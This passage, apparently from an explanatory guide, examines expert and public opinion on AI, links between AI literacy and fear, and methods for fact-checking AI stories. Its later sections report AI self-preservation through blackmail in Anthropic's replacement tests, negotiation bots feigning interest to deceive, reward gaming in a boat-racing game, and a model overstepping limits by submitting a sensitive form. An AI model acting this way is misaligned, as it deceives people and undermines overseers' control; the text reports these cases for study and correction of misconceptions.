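But people also choose where to work. Someone who already believed in 2023 that AI would soon make great discoveries had a good reason to apply to Anthropic, while someone who thought this absurd probably applied elsewhere. Anthropic's staff would then hold different beliefs from people who work elsewhere, even if working there had changed nobody's mind. To separate the two explanations, the company could ask new employees the same questions on their first day and again a year later.

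Money may also influence what staff believe. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a public company worth $1 trillion. Any employee who holds shares would profit if AI turned out to be as powerful as the staff predict, and people tend to believe what would make them rich. Employees also spend their days among colleagues who share these expectations. The 91 percent could still be right, as staff may know things about coming systems that nobody outside the company knows. But the figure covers only one company's employees, so it shouldn't be taken as the view of AI experts in general.

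Other specialists have expected much less. O'Donovan and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. About three-quarters of them thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people at most mental work.

### How experts differ on extinction

The most widely quoted figures on extinction come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 5 percent. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more.

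Readers should be cautious about these estimates because they depended on how the question was worded. Some researchers were asked specifically about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans being unable to control AI. Their median estimate was 10 percent, twice the median for the broader question. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Many respondents evidently had no settled estimate and reacted to how vivid the question was.

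O'Donovan and colleagues object more broadly that the survey treated researchers as if their profession gave them special insight into the future. Knowing how to train an AI system doesn't make someone good at forecasting what society will do with it. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk, and that asking for a probability excludes people who would describe the danger in other terms. Finally, they say such questions reveal little of the uncertainty among researchers. That criticism applies better to headlines about "a 5 percent chance" than to the survey, which found that researchers disagreed enormously.

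In their own survey, from the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to describe their greatest worry in their own words. The most common answers were malicious use (11 percent) and other misuse (10 percent), followed by misinformation and jobs. Existential risk was named by 3 percent, and O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from this that researchers mostly regard AI as a normal technology. However, they counted worries about keeping AI under human control separately, and these made up another 4 percent. Some of the researchers in that group may also have had existential risk in mind.

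The 3 percent and the 5 percent are compatible, because the first is a share of people and the second is a probability. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry most about election fraud, which she already sees happening. The survey that produced the 5 percent is a better guide to how likely researchers think extinction is, and the one that produced the 3 percent is a better guide to what worries them most. Quoting only the 5 percent makes the field sound preoccupied with extinction, while quoting only the 3 percent makes it sound as if hardly anyone takes the possibility seriously.

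### When experts are wrong too

Experts can also be wrong about AI, so the gap between their views and the public's doesn't show how mistaken the public is. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, October 2026) compared forecasts about AI with what happened over the following 18 months. Almost everyone had expected too little progress. The public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, underestimated it the most, and AI experts came closer. The leaders of AI companies expected slightly too much.

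For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic about progress than most, but his forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, was also far too low. He predicted that the best score at the end of 2026 would be 32 percent, and it had reached 94 percent by September.

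Todd's results make the expectations of Anthropic's staff harder to dismiss as a product of commercial interest. They also mean that when the public and experts disagreed about the speed of progress, the experts were usually closer to the truth, though sometimes both groups had to revise their forecasts in the same direction. But Todd scored only short-term forecasts of AI's capabilities and revenue. Someone could make those accurately without being able to predict whether AI will cause mass unemployment by 2045, let alone extinction.

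### Whether the gap is widening

To show that the gap is widening, a pollster would have to question both groups at least twice, with the same wording and the same rule for choosing experts. The change in the gap is

(E₂ − P₂) − (E₁ − P₁)

where E is the share of experts giving an answer, P is the share of the public, and the numbers mark the first and second rounds. In Pew's surveys, 47 percent of experts and 11 percent of the public were more excited than concerned, a gap of 36 points.

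All four results contain sampling error. With samples of the size Pew used, the margin of error is about 3 points for the experts and 1 point for the public. The combined margin for a change in the gap between two rounds is about 4.5 points, so if a second round found a gap of 39 points, the increase could easily be due to chance. This calculation understates the uncertainty because it treats the experts who answered as a random sample of all experts.

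Pew has kept asking Americans how concerned and excited they are about AI, and the share who are more concerned than excited has barely changed since 2024. Any large change in the gap between the public's general feeling and experts' would therefore have to come from experts, but the expert data in this comparison dates from 2024. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025 and plans to repeat its survey of the public regularly. This will show in detail how public opinion changes, but not whether experts' opinions are changing in the same way.

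There is more reason to suspect that the gap has grown on jobs. The share of Americans expecting fewer jobs has risen by 7 points since 2024, which would widen the gap from 25 to 32 points if the experts' share had stayed at 39 percent. But AI has improved faster than most experts expected, and many of them may now expect fewer jobs too. If their share has also risen by 7 points, the gap has not changed.

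Anthropic's survey suggests the opposite. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* reports that the company's pollster asked another 7,613 adults the same questions in late September. The share expecting AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39 to 44 percent. Nobody asked the staff again. If their share was still 91 percent, the gap had narrowed from 52 to 47 points. Their share has little room to rise, so further growth in the public's expectations would probably narrow the gap more. But the rise among the public came over a few weeks in an opt-in panel and could be a passing reaction to the news.

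The gap between AI researchers and the public on extinction risk hasn't been measured even once. Researchers' median estimate of the probability was 5 percent in both 2022 and 2023, but Quinnipiac asked the public how concerned they were, which can't be compared with a probability.

The gap can fairly be called wide on the benefits of AI, on jobs and on how fast AI will improve. It was small or absent on inaccurate information, bias and regulation when Pew measured it. There isn't yet enough evidence to say that the gap is widening on any of these topics. A careful headline writer could say that experts and the public were far apart on jobs in 2024 and that the public has become more pessimistic since.

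## Checking whether people who know more about AI fear it more or less

AI experts are on average less concerned about AI than the public, but teachers and campaigners can't infer from this how learning a little more will affect ordinary people's fears. Headlines on the subject contradict each other. TNW's *TU Darmstadt found the people who know AI best fear it most*, a technology news report, links more knowledge to more fear. Istinye University's *AI Literacy Shapes User Psychology*, the Turkish university's summary of its own research, reports that people's fears decrease as they become more familiar with AI. The two studies measured different fears, and neither tested whether a person's fear changes as they learn more.

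### Keener on AI and more afraid of it

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies in which people who knew less about AI tended to be more open to using it. It also reports that 64 percent of an online sample of 301 people guessed the opposite, and that all 36 executives questioned at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at knowledgeable customers.

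The weakest of the seven studies compared 27 countries. It measured AI literacy with an index of AI talent, which counts things like AI job titles and programming activity. But a country can have many AI engineers and a public that knows little about AI. Where the talent score was twice as high, about 6 percentage points fewer people agreed with statements such as that AI products make their lives easier. The difference shrank to under 4 points after the researchers allowed for income, schooling and life expectancy.

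The other studies tested individuals. In one, 234 undergraduates answered 25 multiple-choice questions about AI, then rated how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (handing in its text unchanged). Students who answered ten more questions correctly gave ratings about half a point lower. In a survey of 401 online workers, those who knew less about AI had used it more often in the previous six months, even after controlling for their general knowledge and their readiness to adopt new technology.

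Tully and colleagues explain this by saying that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. Such people may think that a program needs a sense of humour to predict whether a joke is funny, and be amazed that it can. Someone who knows that the program matches patterns in past jokes is less impressed. In a sample of 1,006 US adults, people with lower test scores agreed more with statements describing AI as magical, such as that it seems like wizardry. This sense of magic accounted for part of their greater willingness to let AI do tasks.

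In the most relevant study, a thousand people took a 17-question test about AI and rated four statements, including "I fear that artificial intelligence will turn against humans", on a seven-point scale. People with five fewer correct answers scored about 0.45 points higher on fear. They also thought AI was less capable, were more in awe of it and were slightly more willing to use it. The link with fear was real but weak. The published figures imply a correlation of about −0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1, so differences in test scores accounted for only about 1 percent of the differences in fear.

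It may seem odd that the same people were more afraid and more willing, but several feelings affect willingness at once. In a simplified version where only awe, fear and perceived capability matter, each extra correct answer changes willingness by

−0.14a + 0.09f + 0.07c

The numbers are the changes in awe, fear and perceived capability that Tully and colleagues measured. The letters a, f and c stand for how strongly each affects people's willingness to use AI. Fear has a plus sign because better-informed people have less fear holding them back. If all three mattered equally, the sum would be slightly positive and knowledge would make people more willing to use AI. The measured change in willingness was −0.04, so awe must have mattered more than the other two.

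The fears were also about humanity as a whole, not about the everyday products people were willing to use. Someone who thinks AI may turn on humanity can still ask a chatbot to write a wedding speech, because avoiding it would not make humanity safer.

To test the explanation, the researchers gave 1,006 people one of two lists of tasks. One list had tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet, and the other had tasks from the same fields that don't, such as checking a news outlet's facts. People who knew less about AI were again keener on it for the first list, but people who knew more were keener on it for the second. This reversal is better evidence for the magic explanation than the earlier surveys, in which people who were keen on AI for some other reason may also have been readier to call it magical.

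Careless answers could still explain part of the pattern. Someone who clicks at random gets a low test score and lands near the middle of every scale. If most careful people prefer a human for a task, the careless ones will therefore look unusually keen on AI. Most of the studies used simple attention checks to screen out some of these people. Among the undergraduates, 42 percent failed the check, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusion.

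### Fear for one's own job

The German evidence linking knowledge of AI to greater fear concerns job loss. TU Darmstadt's *Those who understand AI better are more afraid of losing their jobs* (2026) presents results from the AI Monitor, a survey of more than 2,000 people that the university ran with YouGov. About 43 percent of those with very good knowledge of AI expected that it could soon take over their work. TNW reports that the share was lower among people who understood AI less, but neither TNW nor the university's announcement gives that figure, so readers can't tell how large the difference was.

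TNW's headline presented this as fear of AI in general, which the survey doesn't support. Respondents worried most about AI stating falsehoods and about data protection, and only four in ten thought superintelligence was likely. Even the finding about work is more about perceived risk than fear, and 57 percent of the most knowledgeable group didn't expect AI to take over their work soon.

Peter Buxmann, who led the project, concluded that worry does not come mainly from a lack of information, and that those who understand AI best see its disruptive potential most clearly. He may be right, but people's jobs could also explain why those who know more worry more. According to TU Darmstadt, people who produce texts, analyses, code or other digital work worried much more than people who have to be physically present for their work. Programmers probably also know more about AI than nurses do.

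An invented example shows how much occupation could distort the comparison. Suppose half of desk workers and a fifth of manual workers expect AI to take over their jobs, regardless of how much they know about it. If 80 percent of the knowledgeable group and 40 percent of everyone else work at desks, then 44 percent of the knowledgeable group will expect to be replaced, compared with 32 percent of the others. Knowledge would seem to raise the expectation by 12 percentage points even though it had no effect. Comparing programmers who know a lot about AI with programmers who know little would be a fairer test.

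The German result is compatible with the finding that better-informed people fear AI less. A software developer may think it silly to worry about machines turning against humans, yet expect a machine to be writing her code by next year. What informed people know has also changed. Tully and colleagues submitted their paper in May 2024, more than two years before the German survey came out, and AI improved greatly in between. Informed people in 2024 knew of many things AI did badly, and some of that knowledge was out of date by 2026.

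### Tested and self-rated knowledge

Other researchers have found no clear link between knowledge and perceived risk, in some cases perhaps because they measured knowledge poorly. For *Is Fear Born of Ignorance?*, Sabus, Thurman and Thäsler-Kordonouri (2025) surveyed 1,004 British journalists and tested their knowledge with six questions. Journalists who scored higher were more likely to see AI as an opportunity for journalism, but no less likely to see it as a threat. The journalists could rate AI as both, and on average they leaned clearly towards threat.

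A short test can hide a real link, because luck plays a large part in the score. If two measures are imperfect, the correlation a researcher observes is roughly

r(observed) = r(true) × √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect measurement. Suppose the true correlation between knowledge and seeing AI as a threat were −0.15, and the test and the question about threat had reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. The observed correlation would be about −0.08. The analysis of threat covered 645 of the journalists, and a survey of that size would miss a correlation of −0.08 nearly half the time. Sabus and colleagues can therefore rule out a strong link but not a weak one like that in the American data.

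Many researchers ask people to rate their own AI literacy instead of testing it. Westerbeek, de León and van Weert (2026), in *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare*, analysed answers from 3,915 people in a Dutch panel with a probability sample. They measured literacy by asking how far people agreed that, for example, they notice when AI is personalising what a website or app shows them. People who rated themselves higher did not see automated decisions in healthcare as any more or less risky. The sample was large enough to detect even a very weak link, so self-rated literacy seems to be almost unrelated to the perceived risk of these decisions.

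Another self-rating in the same survey gave a different result. People who said they were more familiar with things such as deepfakes (faked but realistic videos, images or recordings) and algorithms saw automated decisions as slightly riskier but also as more helpful, and the link with helpfulness was stronger. Perhaps having heard of deepfakes reminds people of what can go wrong, while being able to spot personalised content does not. Westerbeek and colleagues also suggest that literacy may alert some people to risks and make others overconfident, so that the two effects cancel out. A knowledge test might separate those groups, which a self-rating combines.

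Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* reports on a survey of 403 people in the United States who rated their own knowledge of AI and their concern about 16 possible harms. Self-rated knowledge did not predict their average level of concern. Similarly, prior familiarity with AI did not predict how risky people at a Harvard event first judged it to be. But only one of the 403 survey respondents claimed to have no knowledge and only ten called themselves experts, so the survey mostly compared people between those extremes. A survey of that size would also fail to detect a correlation of 0.11 about four times in ten.

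### Knowing about AI and using it

Using AI is more consistently linked to less fear. In Germany, 13 percent of people who use generative AI (AI that produces content such as text and images) see it as a threat, compared with 37 percent of those who don't, according to the University of Exeter's *Research shows social divides in how Germans use and perceive Generative AI*. In the Dutch survey, people who asked chatbots health questions saw automated decisions in healthcare as less risky. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, experience, and innovation*, also list having used a chatbot among the main factors associated with Americans' level of concern.

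The simplest explanation is that people get used to AI and find it less alarming than they expected. But frightened people may also avoid it, which would produce the same figures even if using AI calmed no one.

In the survey of journalists, those who said their newsroom had integrated AI more deeply saw it as less of a threat. Employers usually decide how much AI a newsroom uses, so this link is not due only to nervous people avoiding the tools. It still doesn't prove that exposure to AI reduces fear, because journalists who dislike AI may choose to work elsewhere, and those who like it may notice more of it around them. After the researchers controlled for age, gender and how much of an opportunity journalists saw in AI, how threatening they found it did not clearly predict how often they used it, perhaps because work gives people reasons to use a tool they fear.

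Marcinkowski, Lünich and colleagues (2026), in *Monitor Digitale Arbeitsgesellschaft*, reported that in a German survey from July 2025, use of AI at work had risen clearly while worry about AI replacing human work had fallen slightly. They interpreted this as people moving from uncertainty towards views based on experience. A year later, TU Darmstadt found that worry about jobs had risen in every occupational group since 2025. The two surveys asked different questions, but they suggest that workers can get used to AI and then start worrying again when it becomes able to do more of their job.

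### Correlation and cause

The table sorts the findings by what the researchers measured and what they asked people to judge.

| Source | Knowledge or use | What people judged | People with more of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tully and colleagues | 17-question test | AI's effect on humanity | Less afraid |
| Sabus and colleagues | Six-question test | Threat to journalism | No clear difference |
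| Westerbeek and colleagues | Self-rated literacy | Automated decisions in healthcare | No clear difference |
| Westerbeek and colleagues | Self-rated familiarity | Automated decisions in healthcare | See slightly more risk |
| Travis M. | Self-rated knowledge | Average of 16 harms | No clear difference |
| TU Darmstadt | Knowledge (method not stated) | AI taking over their own work | More likely to expect it |
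| Istinye University | Literacy (method not stated) | Anxiety about AI | Less anxious |
| Westerbeek and colleagues | Asking chatbots about health | Automated decisions in healthcare | See less risk |
| Sabus and colleagues | AI in the newsroom | Threat to journalism | See less threat |
| University of Exeter | Using generative AI | AI as a threat | See less threat |

Every row is a correlation. Istinye University says that getting to know AI reduces fear, but its researchers observed only that people who knew more were less anxious. Knowledge may have calmed them, but it is also possible that anxious people avoid reading about AI, or that people with more schooling both know more about AI and have safer jobs. In the last case, a course on how chatbots work would not ease a warehouse worker's worry, because it would not make the job any safer.

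To find out whether learning about AI changes fear of it, researchers would have to teach a randomly chosen group and compare them with people who weren't taught. Tully and colleagues did not do this, explaining that it is hard to change people's AI literacy much in a short time. They warn that educating the public may make AI less appealing by making it seem less magical. That would follow if literacy itself affects how appealing people find AI, but it doesn't mean that education would make people more afraid, since the better-informed people in their data were both less keen on AI and less afraid of it.

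Warning people about specific risks is easier than raising their general AI literacy, and it can have a different effect. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) studied people looking for health information. Those who knew least about how chatbots work trusted them most and were most certain about when to rely on one. Information about the risks brought their trust closer to that of better-informed people, but only the better-informed became more confident in deciding when to rely on a chatbot. A warning may therefore make less-informed people more doubtful about a chatbot without making them surer when to rely on it.

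### Whether knowledge divides people politically

An average can also hide groups that move in opposite directions. In 2012 the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues published a survey of about 1,500 US adults in *Nature Climate Change*. On average, people who understood science and numbers better were slightly less worried about climate change, not more worried as the deficit model predicts. Concern rose slightly with these skills among people who favoured equality and collective action but fell among those who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom, so the two groups were furthest apart among the most scientifically literate.

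Kahan's explanation is that one person's opinion of climate change doesn't affect the climate but considerably affects her standing among her friends. A farmer whose friends all think climate change is a hoax risks that standing by disagreeing with them. If she is good at science, she can find better arguments for the view she already needs to hold.

To look for the same pattern in AI, a researcher could fit the equation

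concern = b₀ + b₁K + b₂C + b₃(K × C)

where K is knowledge and C is 1 for conservatives and 0 for everyone else. The effect of knowledge is b₁ for everyone else and b₁ + b₃ for conservatives. A survey could find a large political gap (b₂) without any sign that knowledge widens it (b₃). Polls that show Democrats to be more concerned than Republicans therefore don't answer the question, and neither does PsyPost's *new research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, which describes attitudes to AI lining up with party loyalty but does not separate people by how much they know.

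The closest counterpart for an AI application is a study of self-driving cars. Peng (2020), in *The Ideological Divide in Public Perceptions of Self-driving Cars*, found that people who were more familiar with the cars or more scientifically literate were less concerned about them and less in favour of regulating them. Both links were weaker among social conservatives, but concern still fell with knowledge in that group, whereas in the climate survey it rose in one camp and fell in the other. Peng suggests that people may absorb new information in a way that favours their worldview. A simpler possibility is that social conservatives object to the cars for reasons that scientific knowledge doesn't address.

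So far, politics may matter less for AI as a whole. In *Understanding public perceptions of revolutionary technology*, Wen and Chen surveyed 502 people in Taiwan about AI's benefits and found that, for AI built for particular tasks, knowledge and science news mattered more than political ideology. They expect ideology to matter more as AI spreads. In the US survey that Travis M. reports, political views did not predict overall concern in October 2025, but conservatives were somewhat less worried about AI causing inequality and discrimination. If knowledge does come to divide people over AI, the divide may start with harms like these, which the parties already disagreed about before AI.

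Even a clear pattern like Kahan's would not prove that teaching people makes them disagree more, since committed partisans may read more about the subjects they fight over. *Factual knowledge can reduce attitude polarization* tested this on gun control. The researchers randomly chose some of 1,011 people to receive a large set of facts, some supporting each side, and paid them a little to learn the facts. People learned facts that went against their views as well as facts that supported them. Their opinions became more moderate, and the change was still visible a month later. The same experiment would work for AI, but choosing the facts would be harder, because the two sides on gun control are well known, while people who worry about AI may have jobs, fraud or extinction in mind.

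## Finding false beliefs about AI and tracing where they come from

To correct someone's beliefs about AI, a teacher or journalist needs to know which ones are wrong and whether they make AI sound more or less dangerous or capable than it is. A low score on a knowledge test shows only that the person has gaps. Errors in either direction can harm people. In 2023 the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a court filing, which then cited cases that the chatbot had made up. He told the judge he had taken it for a kind of "super search engine". The judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

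### How to check a belief

Suppose Ruth's brother says that AI is out of control and blackmailing people. Five steps turn this into something he and Ruth can check.

1. Write the belief as a claim that evidence could show to be false. His remark could mean that criminals use chatbots to write threats, or that an AI system threatened someone on its own. A checkable version is "An AI system has threatened a real person without anyone telling it to."
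2. Separate facts from forecasts and value judgements. Whether a model has written a threat is a question of fact. Whether models will often do so in five years is a forecast, and whether a company should sell such a model is partly a question of values. Only the factual claim can be false today.
3. Find the first source, meaning the person or document closest to the event, and ask how that source knows.
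4. Compare the source with what people repeated. Words such as "in a test" or "could" often drop out on the way.
5. Date the claim. In 2023 many guides advised people to spot fake photos by counting the fingers, because image generators drew hands badly. The generators improved, and anyone who still relies on that advice will accept a lot of fakes.

Some claims remain unresolved after all five steps. "Nobody has found evidence that this happened" is a weaker claim than "this did not happen", and the difference is bigger when people haven't looked very hard.

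### The chatbots with a secret language

In June 2017, *Deal or No Deal* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) described chatbots that researchers at Facebook had trained to bargain over books, hats and balls. The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. They then practised against another bot and received a higher reward for a better deal. The reward did not depend on good English, and when both bots kept learning at once, they drifted away from human language. The researchers therefore let only one bot learn at a time, and the paper covers the matter in a single sentence.

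Weeks later the story was world news. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017) collected some of the coverage, including a British tabloid asking "Are machines taking over?" and an Australian television channel declaring an "artificial intelligence emergency". Many reporters suggested that Facebook had shut the bots down out of fear. In fact, according to Kahn (2026) in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, the researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, and a private shorthand was useless for that, so they changed the settings and carried on.

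The bots did develop a shorthand, but nobody shut them down out of fear. The reporters also missed a result that matters more for AI risk. Some bots feigned interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could later give it up as a concession, although nobody had programmed them to deceive.

The story resurfaced in early 2026, when AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for bots, appeared to ask for private channels that humans couldn't read. A researcher traced two of the three most widely shared screenshots to people marketing AI messaging apps and found that the third showed a post that had never existed. Moltbook did pose a real danger to its users, though. Kahn reports that a security firm found it had left 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access keys unprotected.

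### The drone that killed its operator

At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI testing, described a drone trained to prioritize destroying missile sites but required to get a human's permission to fire. In his account, the drone killed its operator when the operator refused permission. After more training taught it not to kill the operator, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's orders.

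The society's published report presented this as a real exercise, using the words "one simulated test saw", which Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted at the time. The passage appeared under the heading "Is Skynet here already?", a reference to the AI in the *Terminator* films (Fear of Landing, *Be Nice to Your Drone*).

Hamilton corrected his account within days. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reports that he admitted he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson also told The War Zone that no such simulation had taken place.

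Asking how Hamilton knew about the test would have caught this error, because there was no test for him to watch or read the results of. Comparing the headlines with the first source would not have caught it, because many people repeated the society's report accurately.

Hamilton still called the outcome "plausible", and the correction doesn't refute that. AI systems do find unwanted ways to earn rewards. In 2016 an OpenAI system playing a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, because this scored more points than finishing the race. A teacher can use this real example to explain the problem.

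### The models that blackmailed people

In May 2025 Anthropic published a safety report on Claude Opus 4, then its newest model. Testers had given the model access to the emails of a fictional company. According to a passage quoted by Willison in *Agentic Misalignment*, the emails implied that the company would soon replace the model and that the engineer in charge of replacing it was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. According to Fortune (2025), the testers had left it no real options except to accept being replaced or attempt blackmail.

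Anthropic then ran similar tests on 16 models from several companies. Fortune (2025) reported in June that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had resorted to blackmail 96 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 79 percent. It is easy to hear "96 percent" as the share of users whom the model blackmails. The chance of this kind of blackmail in real use is

P(blackmail) = P(situation) × P(blackmail | situation)

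where the last term is the chance of blackmail once the model is in such a situation. The test estimated only that term. If one office in a million gave a model the same motive and the same secret, about one in a million would see blackmail, provided the model behaved as it did in the test.

Retellings of the blackmail test don't always make clear that the victim was fictional. Vermes (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*, wrote that during testing the model ended up "blackmailing a human user", but the victim was an engineer in a made-up story. The researchers' own wording is hardly clearer. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, recall "experimental scenarios where models would blackmail a user".

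Anthropic called a harsher version of the test "extremely contrived". In that version, a model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. People who want to play the result down make a different mistake when they apply the quote to the milder version. An artificial test can still show that a model will do something nobody asked it to do.

Both the alarming claim and the reassuring one are now out of date. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that a later model, Claude Haiku 4.5, never attempted blackmail in the same evaluation. Models have also now misbehaved outside invented scenarios. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude had, among other things, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic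 judged the effects minimal.

*Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) covered that disclosure. The headline on the page leaves out the words "during testing", which appear in the title that browsers and search engines use. Readers who don't see those words may think the incident happened to an ordinary customer, while readers who see them and remember the blackmail story may assume that the website was imaginary too.

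### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, failures hit Microsoft's email service, US air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA). On 16 November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News, "I believe that it's the SI", meaning superintelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Mullin got this theory from one contact in the technology industry, whom he wouldn't name. In the same interview, Mullin said he was 98 percent certain there was no cyberattack.

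*DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages* (Edwards, 2026) quotes Mullin accurately, but its headline presents a theory the secretary heard from a contact as the position of the Department of Homeland Security. Lichtenberg's article has three different headlines. In the mildest, the security chief is "floating" AI as the cause. In the strongest, the White House is starting to admit that bank accounts and airline tickets are "under attack from rogue AI". Mullin had passed on a theory that programs which write and repair code change things faster than old systems can cope with. He had not described an attack or a rogue system.

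"AI caused the outages" is really several claims, and the evidence for them differs.

| Claim | Evidence by late November |
| --- | --- |
| An AI system, or hackers using one, attacked these organisations | The government and the companies reported no evidence of any cyberattack behind the outages |
| AI agents or the code they wrote broke something by accident | Microsoft ruled this out for its own outage; Mullin's contact suspected it elsewhere but offered no proof |
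| AI found security flaws, and hurried repairs caused failures | The director of national intelligence gave this as the cause at the NSA |

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes the indirect route in the last row. AI tools find weaknesses in widely used software, organisations rush to fix them before hackers exploit them, and some systems fail to restart. The article also reports a real cyberattack that month on an unclassified CIA system, a separate event that is easy to confuse with the rest.

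Other causes had nothing to do with AI. Flights stopped because workers replacing copper wire with fibre-optic cable had flooded an old network with data, according to ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026). Some experts thought the official accounts plausible but short on detail. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science, complained in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) that "no one has fully explained anything". A careful checker would therefore write that nobody has produced evidence of an AI attack, rather than that AI played no part.

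### A thing that AI would never learn

Mistakes that understate AI rarely cause a panic, so fewer fact-checkers look into them. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a system trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object lying on it. LeCun thought this was so obvious that no text explained it, and said that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn it. By early 2023, OpenAI's chatbots correctly answered what would happen to the object.

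LeCun gave a reason for his claim, and one question isn't enough to test his broader view that text alone gives a system a poor grasp of the physical world. But his "never" was wrong within about a year. A leaflet or lesson on the limits of AI should name the system and the month, as in "in January 2022 the best language models often failed at this", so that readers can see when the statement needs checking again.

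### Films, headlines, marketing and campaigns

Films give people a ready-made picture of AI, as the Skynet heading shows, but it is hard to tell how much fear they cause. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found in 2018 that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The films may have persuaded them, or people who already had such worries may enjoy these films. Fiction may also have influenced how AI actually behaves. Anthropic said in a public post, quoted by Vermes, that it traced the blackmail to internet text "that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

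The evidence on news incentives is stronger, though it doesn't concern AI. The website Upworthy used to show different headlines for the same story to randomly chosen readers and keep the one that drew the most clicks. Claire Robertson and colleagues analysed about 105,000 of these headlines in 2023 and found that each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3 percent. An editor who keeps the headlines that get the most clicks will drift towards ones like "under attack from rogue AI" without intending to mislead anyone.

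Companies can gain from exaggerating what their products do, and sometimes how dangerous they are. Vermes accuses the AI industry of advertising threats to sell the solutions. That motive may exist, but it is a poor reason to dismiss the blackmail result. Anthropic's own model was among the worst performers, and other laboratories could repeat the test on their own models.

Campaigners make similar charges against each other. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and know more about the risks than they tell the public. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of fearmongering to get regulation that would suit it. Both accusations are about motives, so they give a reader reason to check the original source but don't show that its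 claims are false.

### What people notice and what they miss

Starting from a list of rumours reveals only the errors on that list, and people can also lack beliefs they need. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) looked for both false and missing beliefs by surveying 960 people in the United States. They wrote 24 short scenarios, based on publicly reported incidents, about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. In one, a user cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks for nut-free recipes. Each scenario illustrated one of 12 ways generative AI fails, and eight specialists checked that it did.

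Participants widely recognised failures that show up in a chatbot's answers, such as hallucination, where it states something made up as if it were true. They often overlooked failures that begin earlier, such as a developer collecting training data in a harmful way. This makes sense because users can catch wrong answers, but even after years of daily use they never see the training data.

The participants came from an opt-in panel, so the exact shares may not hold for all Americans. The method is still useful for planning a campaign, because a scenario followed by an open question lets people describe a problem in their own words without prompting.

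### Correcting a belief afterwards

Nearly all the good evidence on correcting false beliefs comes from politics, health and invented news stories, not AI, but it is fairly encouraging. In 2021 Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood published experiments on 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Reading a fact-check lowered belief in the false claim by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects lasted more than two weeks. Seeing the false claim alone raised belief by less than 0.07 points. Wood and Porter also tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and found no case where a correction strengthened the false belief, as many communicators fear it will.

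A correction can work better if it replaces the false explanation with another one. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read about a warehouse fire and were told that a closet had held paint and gas cylinders. A later message said the closet had been empty. Many remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint when asked why there was so much smoke. They mentioned it less often if the correction also offered another cause, such as arson.

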